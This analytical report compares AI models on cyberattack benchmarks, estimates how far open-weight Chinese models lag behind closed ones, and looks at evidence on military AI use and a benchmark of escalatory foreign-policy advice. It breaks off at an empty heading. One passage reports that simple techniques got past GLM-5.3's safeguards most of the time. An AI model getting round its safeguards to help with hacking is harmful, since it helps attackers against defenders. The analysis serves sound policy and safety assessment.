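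Other limits could make the scores too low. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published earlier in July, UK AISI said it had probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it had made no special effort to get the best performance from them. An attacker who downloads a model can make that effort, for example by training it further on hacking tasks or letting it run for longer.

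### Why was K3 weaker at cyberattacks?

One possible explanation is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5. The Decoder argued that the cyber results fit the accusation. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced help with cyberattacks, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming but very little hacking. A model trained on it could match Claude at building web pages without learning to write exploits.

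Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, took a different view, telling The Information that K3 challenges the perception that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones.

The theory is plausible, but K3's mathematics results suggest it isn't the full explanation. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert problems, K3 got about 39 percent right, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic came close to 90 percent, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. Safety filters aren't meant to block mathematics. A simpler possibility is that K3 was good at common tasks but fell behind on very difficult ones of any kind. If so, the gap didn't show up on the frontend leaderboard partly because the web pages most people request aren't hard enough to reveal it.

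### After the weights came out

UK AISI had said that once Moonshot released K3's weights, it would test the model in the same way as other open-weight models, with dozens of narrower tasks, graded from beginner to expert, and more ranges. As of 25 November, its blog listed no such test. The joint assessment, which the institutes updated on 12 August, therefore seems to be the best public government evidence about K3.

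How American officials used the cyber result is less clear than how Sacks used the ranking. CAISI then tested the next strong Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and published its assessment on 17 September.

Moonshot changed its approach with K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. When it announced the model on 24 October, it said it had removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the exercises used in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), while keeping general coding skills. According to ChinaTechNews's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), the company said it aims to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". In the same month, China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware.

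If the filtering works, a model's general coding rank will become an even worse guide to its hacking ability, because the developer will have deliberately separated the two. An official could then overestimate the danger of a highly ranked model and underestimate that of a lower-ranked one whose developer did no filtering.

Moonshot's promise is also weaker than it may appear, because it concerns the frontier rather than a fixed level of danger. K3 was far below the frontier in July, so the new policy would have allowed Moonshot to publish it, even though the model could already break into a small company's network in a simulation.

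### When two cyber benchmarks disagree

Officials cannot determine which model is best simply by replacing Arena with a cyber benchmark. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3, it compared the model with Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model, on several cyber tests. Noahpinion, a blog on economics and politics, quotes the figures from a news agency's report.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 83.8% |
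| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

Every row except the first clearly favors Mythos 5, which completed more attack-development tasks in two hours than GLM-5.3 did in six. A journalist who saw only the first row could write that a Chinese model had overtaken America's most famous hacking model.

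CyberGym has 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects. Lee and Brumley explain that a model passes if it can reproduce a flaw by making the program crash, which is one of the lower rungs of their ladder. Two models can therefore do equally well on CyberGym and still differ greatly in their ability to turn a crash into control of the target.

GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym was also small, and the result is best read as a tie. If Z.ai ran the whole benchmark, the gap of 0.7 percentage points amounts to about ten of 1,507 tasks, which is well within the range of chance.

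The way testers run a benchmark also affects the results. When Lee and Brumley prompted the models with advice partway through each run, the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox rose from 13 to 22, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's number fell from 16 to 8. The 54 percent that Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3 and the 32 percent that the two governments reported for K3 may therefore not be strictly comparable.

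Independent testers nevertheless agree that GLM-5.3 was a large step up for open-weight models. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In tests by the security company Irregular, it completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. The reassurance some readers took from K3's low scores in July was therefore out of date by September.

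Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but their finding matches what the two governments saw when K3 attempted attacks without resistance. They also note that defenders can use GLM-5.3 to secure their own systems.

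Noahpinion adds that Mythos 5 was only the best American model available outside a laboratory, since Anthropic says it has stronger ones internally. This matters to an official who wants to know which country is ahead. A hospital's security team has a more immediate problem, because criminals can download GLM-5.3 but not an unreleased American model. The most useful results for that team come from running ExploitBench and the simulated attacks on the models its likely attackers can get.

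## How far do general rankings and security tests agree?

Arena's voters ranked Kimi K3 first at building web pages, but it was well behind the leading American models at writing exploits. General rankings can still be of some use for security, because a model that does well on one hard test usually does well on others, and hacking ability probably follows this pattern to some degree. How closely it follows matters most when comparing models that are near each other in general ability, as the best American and Chinese models often are.

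### One number for many abilities

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made the strongest case for ranking models on a single scale. The team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gathered 1,324 scores that 179 models had earned on 38 benchmarks. The average model had taken only seven of the tests, so a simple average would have rewarded models for taking easy ones. The researchers instead gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumed that

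score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Each benchmark has its own slope α, which sets how sharply scores rise as models improve.

One number per model predicts its benchmark scores well, which suggests that a model's abilities are related. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula that uses this number accounts for an average of 81 percent of the variation in models' results. That figure somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy, because the researchers had fitted it to the same scores.

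They also ran a stricter check with METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time. They used about 60 percent of the models METR had tested to work out how task length rises with capability, then predicted the task lengths for the rest. The predictions accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of task length. For the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to compare, the median was 62 percent. A cyberattack is also a long piece of technical work on a computer, so there is good reason to think a general index carries some information about hacking.

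But much of the agreement probably comes from comparing old models with new ones. GPT-5 is better than GPT-4 at nearly everything, so any sensible test would rank it higher. Officials more often want to compare two recent models. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models at the time were within about 0.2 units of one another, while the best model's score was rising by about 0.55 units a year. Less than five months of progress therefore separated the top ten.

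A model's particular strengths can matter more than its general capability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. The paper also cites an analysis by Greg Burnham that found a second factor in much the same data and called it "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Hacking requires coding far more than vision, so two models with the same general score could differ considerably in how much they would help a hacker.

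### Do security results follow the general factor?

The benchmarks in the study lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so they can't settle how well a general score predicts cyber results. Data published by CAISI allow a small check. In its late 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, CAISI reported scores for seven models on eight benchmarks, including two sets of hacking tasks, CVE-Bench and Cybench. Across those seven models, scores on SWE-Bench Verified have a correlation of 0.88 with CVE-Bench and 0.74 with Cybench. For MMLU-Pro, the test of broad knowledge, the correlations are only 0.57 and 0.27. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 89.3 percent on MMLU-Pro, close to GPT-5's 89.8, but solved 40.0 percent of Cybench, compared with GPT-5's 73.5.

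Seven models are too few to estimate correlations precisely, but newer results fit the same pattern. The table gives percentage scores from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026).

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (developing exploits) | 57.2 | 40.7 | 38.1 | 21.4 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 80.1 | 78.0 | 60.7 | 41.7 |
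| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 89.6 | 81.0 | 87.1 | 75.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 92.9 | 95.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| SMT 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 95.0 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 97.8 |

PortBench has nothing to do with security, but it ranks the four models in the same order as ExploitBench. The mathematics test ranks Mythos Preview last, although it is the best of the four at developing exploits. That test has only 58 problems, and all four models solved nearly all of them, so first and last place are about two problems apart. A general test can therefore provide useful evidence about cyber ability if it is hard and involves similar work, but it provides very little once the leading models have nearly perfect scores.

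There is less evidence on Arena's votes, and some of it suggests that they disagree with security tests. In July, K3 outranked Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena's text board but scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, while CAISI had measured 38 percent for Opus 4.8 earlier that month. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was tied for first place on Epoch AI's cyber index in October. A month later, OpenAI had none of the top fifteen places on Arena's text board. These cases are a biased sample because they stand out, and a fair test would need Arena scores and cyber results for several dozen models. It might well find a high correlation over three years of models and a low one among the current top twenty.

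There is even less to compare in biology. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and found that it answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did. The test measured how readily the model answered, not whether its answers were correct. A general science score might indicate a model's knowledge, but it would not show how often the model refuses sensitive questions.

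### How item response theory works

CAISI combines its test results with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for marking exams. Suppose two students each get half the questions right, but one sat a much harder paper. The method estimates how difficult each question is from who answered it correctly, and gives the student with the harder paper a higher mark. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. In the points that CAISI reports, the formula is

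P(model solves task) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(θ − δ)/400))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. This is the Arena formula with a task in place of the second model. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks.

In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, CAISI put that model at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Imagine one easy task with a difficulty of 400 and one hard task with a difficulty of 1,200. The formula gives these chances of success:

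| Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro (800) | GPT-5.5 (1,260) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (400) | 91% | 99% |
| Hard (1,200) | 9% | 59% |

The gap between the models' success rates is 8 percentage points on the easy task and 50 on the hard one, although their abilities are the same in both rows. On each task, GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 14 times those of DeepSeek's model. On the easy one, for example, the odds are 141 to 1 and 10 to 1. A test made up of easy tasks would make the two models look nearly equal.

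A 400-point lead on CAISI's scale means ten times the odds of solving a given task, while on Arena it means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. If Arena's users asked only for things that two models both do well, one model could lead the other by 400 points on CAISI's scale and tie with it on Arena.

CAISI's version of the method makes the strong assumption that a more able model has the same advantage on every task. A model with unusual training in hacking would violate that assumption. The overall score also gives equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so cyber accounts for only a fifth of DeepSeek's 800 points. CAISI partly addressed this in July by fitting a separate cyber scale for GLM-5.2, and its results differed from those of the overall scale.

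### How many months behind?

Governments and analysts usually use such scores to estimate a capability lag. They find the older model that a new one matches and count the months between them. Estimates published in 2026 ranged from two to eight months.

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5. It found that GLM-5.2 was similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and similar in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, which implies a lag of about six months overall and four months in cyber ability.

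UK AISI compared the same two Chinese models with closed models on cyber tasks alone. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry made a similar comparison for GLM-5.3, using an index that Epoch AI builds from cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI's general index gives shorter lags. Epoch AI put the average lag for open-weight models at three months in October 2025 and raised it to four for the first months of 2026.

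The most recent estimate, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), is based on a general index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

| Source and date | Comparison | Model | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | China and US | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
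| CAISI, July | China and US | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | China and US | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July | Open and closed | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber, narrow tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| UK AISI, July | Open and closed | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May | Open and closed | Best open-weight models | General | 4 months on average |
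| Barry, October | Open and closed | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Open and closed | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 months |

Comparing open models with closed ones gives similar results to comparing Chinese models with American ones, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. An official worried about criminals needs to know how far open models lag behind closed ones, whatever country they come from. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the best closed models, so the open-weight lag would double if Chinese laboratories stopped publishing their weights. If the concern is the Chinese state, the official needs to compare the two countries' best models, including Chinese models that are not open. Epoch AI's data list several of Alibaba's models, such as Qwen3-Max,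 as available only through a programming interface.

The table doesn't settle whether Chinese models are further behind in cyber than in general ability. Epoch AI's figures suggest they are, but CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. Sources also disagree about whether the gap is shrinking. The lag UK AISI found had narrowed from between six and ten months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* suggests that the American lead may be growing.

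### Why the estimates differ

Some of the spread in lag estimates arises because they count to different dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and its lag grew to 93 days because 29 more days passed. UK AISI counts to a model's release, while Epoch AI's cyber estimate counts to October. Mantell and Stewart report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 with 157 and GPT-5.5 with 162. The two GPT models came out in early March and late April. Counting to the end of August, when Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights, rather than to October would make the lag four to six months, which is close to what UK AISI found for GLM-5.2.

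The choice of tests matters more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, V4 Pro looked about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found the eight-month lag on its own set of tests. On GPQA Diamond, a well-known public test, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 91. On PortBench, which CAISI has not published, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60.

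This may be because developers tune their models for well-known tests, or because the answers have leaked into the training data. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had a similar weakness. The company placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than even the older Opus 4.6.

But tuning can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek's model also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking puzzles that CAISI describes as public. It solved about 32 percent of them, compared with 71 percent for GPT-5.5. These puzzles and PortBench are both difficult, whereas all the leading models do well on GPQA Diamond. Difficulty may therefore explain as much of the gap as secrecy does. To separate the two effects, CAISI would have to compare public and unpublished tasks that are equally hard.

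Lags are also longer on long tasks than on short ones. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on 70 narrow tasks and nearly seven months behind on "The Last Ones", the simulated company network that K3 later attacked. DeepSeek V4 Pro was more than seven months behind on that range, since it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the cyber frontier even then. Small differences in reliability would have this effect because they add up over the range's 32 steps. UK AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of its plan.

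Tests of "cyber ability" can also measure different skills. The security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Their benchmarks covered investigating incidents and discovering flaws. CAISI tested whether the model could turn known flaws into working exploits, and it scored little more than a third as high as Mythos Preview. Both findings can be right, and a company choosing a model to help its security staff would reasonably give more weight to Graphistry's and Semgrep's results.

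Training aimed at one field can quickly shrink a model's lag in that field. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed all the improvement to further training. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only two months after GLM-5.2. By contrast, Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so that model's three-month lag on a general index is a particularly poor guide to its lag in cyber.

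The computing budget also affects results. CAISI allowed up to a million tokens for each hacking puzzle, counted by a formula that gives most of the weight to the tokens the model writes. UK AISI gave models five attempts at each narrow task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. When it raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still matched the same older models, so that result, at least, doesn't depend on a tight token limit.

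But the same number of tokens costs much more with some models than with others. UK AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full run of 100 million tokens on its range would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help if the model fails by bad luck, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

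Stating the estimates in months also makes them all look more precise than they are. Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, a general score of 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval contains the scores of both GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6. Taken literally, the interval means Kimi K2.6 could have been anywhere from eight months behind the frontier to level with it. Many of the models took the same tests, so their errors are probably related and the true uncertainty is smaller, but it is still wrong to treat a change from three months to four as a trend.

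A lag in months also doesn't show how much capability improved in that time. Some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that UK AISI has observed came in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In June, GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from February, before those jumps. Its four-month lag was shorter than the lag in 2025, but it may have been further behind in capability.

### Can outsiders trust CAISI?

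CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also administers export controls on chips. A finding that China is well behind could support the claim that the controls work. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench to check the result, and a Chinese official would have good reason to doubt a test that an American agency wrote, ran and kept private.

CAISI has taken some precautions. It committed to its tests before seeing DeepSeek's results, so it could not pick tests on which DeepSeek did badly. It reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond, which is evidence that it had set the model up properly. For GLM-5.2, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai on the mathematics tests, and said that scores would have been 5 to 10 percent lower without it. Some of its findings are also unwelcome to American companies. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar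 ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

UK AISI provides the best outside check on CAISI's work. Using its own narrow tasks, it matched GLM-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6, as CAISI had done with different cyber tests. This agreement strongly supports CAISI's cyber estimate, but not the eight-month figure for DeepSeek, because UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results. A sceptic could also question how independent the check is, since Britain is a close American ally and the two institutes work together, as they did on K3.

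Epoch AI, a private research group that publishes much of its data, also finds that the best open-weight models are several months behind in cyber. It estimates a general lag of four months, half of CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek. The two figures don't directly contradict each other, because they cover different models and one is an average, but they suggest that eight months is at the high end. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the cyber scores come from only a few tests.

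The most persuasive support for CAISI comes from DeepSeek, which had reason to disagree. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that DeepSeek's own technical paper put V4 about three to six months behind the best models. DeepSeek and the American government therefore agree that the model was behind, but differ by a few months on how far. UK AISI and Epoch AI cannot settle the difference because neither has checked CAISI's unpublished tests. CAISI could better answer its critics by letting an outside group inspect PortBench, or by publishing old versions as it writes new ones. It has said it will release a detailed description.

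### Models that no public ranking includes

All these lags depend on which models the public can see. Raschka counts from the day a closed model became publicly available, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic has said it has stronger models than the ones it sells. Epoch AI's data list a Google DeepMind system for mathematicians as "Unreleased", with no score.

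Defenders with access to Claude Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. The public could not try the model, so a ranking that relied on public access would have missed the most important cyber model of the spring. Government testers at CAISI did have access. They tested the model with its system-level safeguards off and published the scores.

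Chinese laboratories hold models back too. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights to test and strengthen the safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai must have had the model for at least two weeks before anyone could download it.

The lag between the models that American and Chinese laboratories have in private is the public lag, plus the time the American laboratory held its model before release, minus the time the Chinese laboratory held its own. If the public lag is three months, the American laboratory waited four months and the Chinese one waited one, the private lag is six months. If the waiting times were reversed, it would be zero. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the waiting times well enough to calculate the private lag for real models, and stricter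 safety rules in one country would change those times.

The uncertainty about China is greater because American testers have fewer ways to reduce it. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers. It can't do that with a model that a Chinese company keeps for its own use or supplies only to the army. Public rankings would look the same whether or not any such model was well ahead of everything China has published.

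The public lag is close to the right measure for judging the danger from criminals, provided that it is a lag in cyber ability and nobody steals a stronger model's weights.

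## What shows whether AI makes armed forces more effective?

A criminal can use an open-weight model on the day its developer publishes it. An army first has to install the model on its secure networks, connect it to its data and weapons, test it, train people to use it and change the way they work. The model then has to help the army against an enemy who is trying to make it fail. An army with a better model can lose its advantage at any of these steps.

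### From a model to a military result

| Step | What an official needs to know | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Can the people who need the model use it on the networks that hold their secrets? | Security approvals and user numbers for each classified network |
| Connection | Does the model get current data, and can its output reach the people and weapons that act on it? | Checks on the age and accuracy of the data, and tests of the whole system |
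| Testing | How often does it fail in bad weather, with missing data or under deception? | Error rates in realistic conditions |
| Training | Do users know when to distrust it? | Exercises with planted errors that count how many the users catch |
| Procedures | Does the whole task improve, or does work pile up at the next stage? | The same task with and without AI, timed from start to finish |
| Combat | Does the advantage last once the enemy adapts? | Results over time, compared with similar units that lack the system |

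Nobody can answer these questions from Arena's votes. Its users write their own prompts on a public website, without secret intelligence or a commander's plan, and an enemy has no reason to deceive the model there. A high score may be a good reason to test a model early, since general ability helps with most tasks, but it doesn't replace the tests.

Highly ranked models may not be available to armed forces. In late November 2026, Google, Meta and Anthropic held the top fifteen places on Arena's text board. The Pentagon gives its staff commercial AI tools through a portal called GenAI.mil. In September, these included Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). Google is the only company on both lists. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had added ChatGPT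 only at the end of August, for unclassified work, after months of security testing.

Contract terms can also keep a model out of military use. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, reports that Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified government networks. After Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

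Models that soldiers can reach from an office may be useless in the field. The Cipher Brief notes that OpenAI's Pentagon contract covers only cloud access, so nobody can build its models into weapons, sensors or the equipment troops carry. An enemy would try to cut the connection early in a war. The US Army announced a project in March 2026 to develop AI that works when communications fail, but the project is still at an early stage.

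### What would a military benchmark measure?

Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, searched a large repository of research papers for benchmark studies of language models. In *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, they report that the number of these studies grew from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, and that only about 2 percent related to defence. Most of those dealt with cyberattacks or biosecurity.

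These counts are rough, because they come from a simple search and can't include classified tests. If the 2 percent applies to 2025, that is about 160 studies, three times as many as the whole field produced in 2022. But if we exclude studies of cyberattacks and biosecurity, few remain on the work that fills most of a headquarters' day, such as planning, supply and intelligence analysis.

Jensen and Atalan argue that armed forces should measure uplift rather than output. A software company can price each bug a model fixes, but a battle plan has no market price. They propose measuring decision time saved, errors avoided and reliability under uncertainty, with separate measures for targeting, logistics, cyber defence and intelligence. They also want to know whether a system detects deception and adjusts its confidence when new intelligence arrives. The options it proposes must comply with the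 law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain.

Officials would need several of these measures together, because the easiest way to save decision time is to stop checking. The two researchers warn of a force that "simply makes bad decisions faster".

Their main recommendation is to run regular uplift studies. Suppose 40 planning teams do the same exercise, and a randomly chosen half get the AI. The organisers hide a trap in the material, such as a hospital inside a site that the files list as an ammunition depot. Officers who don't know which teams had the AI then grade the plans. If the AI teams finish in two hours while the others take five, but miss the hospital twice as often, a commander can decide whether the speed is worth the risk, or change the procedure and test it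 again.

Jensen and Atalan propose that their own institute, CSIS, lead a project to build such tests, which gives CSIS an interest in the matter. Their diagnosis is still persuasive. They compare the present situation to fielding a fighter jet without flight tests, and they want evaluators to treat a model like a junior staff officer who must interpret a commander's intent when orders are ambiguous.

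### Would the model advise war?

Jensen and Reynolds had already helped build one test of this kind. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), they and their colleagues asked seven language models for advice in international crises. Specialists wrote 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The team then varied the countries in these scenarios to produce 66,473 questions.

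In one scenario, a country has declared a border treaty void, while its neighbour considers the matter settled. The model must advise the first country either to accept its neighbour's position or to send troops into the disputed area. Some of the escalation scenarios add a middle option, such as a threat of force. A few scenarios fit more than 1,500 combinations of countries, so the researchers averaged the answers within each scenario before combining results across scenarios.

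The models differed most on escalation, the only subject where the differences were statistically significant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o tended to recommend restraint, while Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended force most often. The 8B Llama model also chose force much more often than the 70B Llama model. Gemini 1.5 Pro often chose force when its only options were force and no force, but it usually recommended a threat when it could.

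The advice also depended on which country was asking. When given two options, Gemini, Qwen2 and the small Llama model recommended force to the United States and the United Kingdom more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* similarly reports that eight models all gave more escalatory advice to the United States, the United Kingdom and France than to China and Russia. The countries didn't all face the same crises, but the results hardly changed when the researchers kept only the scenarios that all five main countries shared.

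The benchmark has no answer key because experts disagree about when a state should use force. A model that always advises restraint might encourage an aggressor, so the results measure the models' leanings rather than their skill. Gemini's answers show that these leanings depend on the choices offered. The team tested the models only in English. The models date from 2024, so the scores are not a guide to current systems.

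The method is still useful because a foreign ministry could run it on two models that write equally well and learn that one recommends force far more often. An Arena vote on the same question would record which answer the user preferred, but not whether that answer recommended an invasion. The next step would be an uplift study to test whether a model's advice changes officials' decisions, since an experienced diplomat may ignore it.

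### How widely do armed forces use AI?

The US military has adopted AI quickly by its own count. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a strategy stating that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of moving imperfectly. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) reported that 1.5 million Pentagon workers were using GenAI.mil by June. In September James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day. About 80,000 had been using generative AI when the administration took office.

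A day after Harper reported those figures, Graham (2026) reported a higher one in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The two reports conflict, because a system can't have more users in one week than it has ever had. The officials may have used data from different dates or counted users differently. Either way, the total includes people who use the portal to draft reports to Congress. Arena's text board is a reasonable guide to which model people will like for this kind of office work, but such work is weak evidence of how AI would perform in combat.

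At the time of Mazol's talk, the Pentagon had yet to deploy frontier models across its secret and top-secret networks. Mazol also called computing power one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges, because the Pentagon can't train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre.

Palantir's Maven Smart System is closer to combat. It combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders choose and plan strikes. It had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to more than $1 billion in 2025, and in March 2026 it ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record", which gives it a long-term place in the budget. The Marine Corps widened its access to Maven from 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).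 An official said Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

These figures cover purchases and use. At the September conference, Cameron Stanley, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, called the results "magic on the battlefield", but neither Stanley nor Mazol compared units that had Maven with units that didn't. Stanley also said the department is good at using AI for tactical tasks but not at connecting the data on its supplies, which it would need to do in a war lasting 90 or 180 days. Faster strikes use up missiles sooner, so an army that improves only its targeting may soon run short of them.

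The public evidence on China is much thinner. The Cipher Brief cites the American intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, which calls China the most capable competitor in AI. The article describes fast deployment of autonomous drones, work on drone swarms and a system that lets the state draw civilian AI companies directly into military projects. It also cites an American think tank's analysis, which found DeepSeek's models being used to modernise China's military health care.

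The article concludes from this that China can put its technology companies to work for its army "tomorrow", while the United States has to pass a law first. That conclusion is too strong, because an order to a company doesn't show that a brigade uses its product well, and a military hospital is far from the front line. The article also gives no Chinese user numbers or trial results to compare with the Pentagon's.

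### Ukraine's self-guiding drones

The clearest example of AI improving a military result may be drone guidance in Ukraine, which does not involve chatbots. An ordinary attack drone depends on a radio link to its pilot, and Russian jamming can cut that link before the drone reaches its target. A drone with its own guidance can follow the target in its camera image and steer the rest of the way without the link. Polyakova writes that such drones have raised strike success from as low as 20 percent to as high as 80 percent.

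If those figures are right, Ukraine needs an average of 1.25 drones for each hit rather than five. That could matter more to an army than any difference between two chatbots. But Polyakova names no source for the figures and, by using "as low as" and "as high as", compares the worst results without the technology with the best results with it, so the typical improvement is probably smaller. The drones with the technology may also have gone to the best crews or flown on days with less jamming.

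A fair trial would give the guidance system to a random half of otherwise identical drones and have the same crews fly both kinds in the same weeks. The army would have to repeat the trial every few months, because the enemy would adapt with better camouflage, decoys or new defences. A Ukrainian developer, Matviyuk, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. This needn't contradict the 80 percent, since a drone may be good at tracking a target that a pilot has chosen but poor at finding one itself.

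The drone's guidance system needs a small vision model that runs on its onboard computer. Arena has no leaderboard for such models, so a country could lead the world in them without having any chatbots in the rankings.

### Maven in the Iran war

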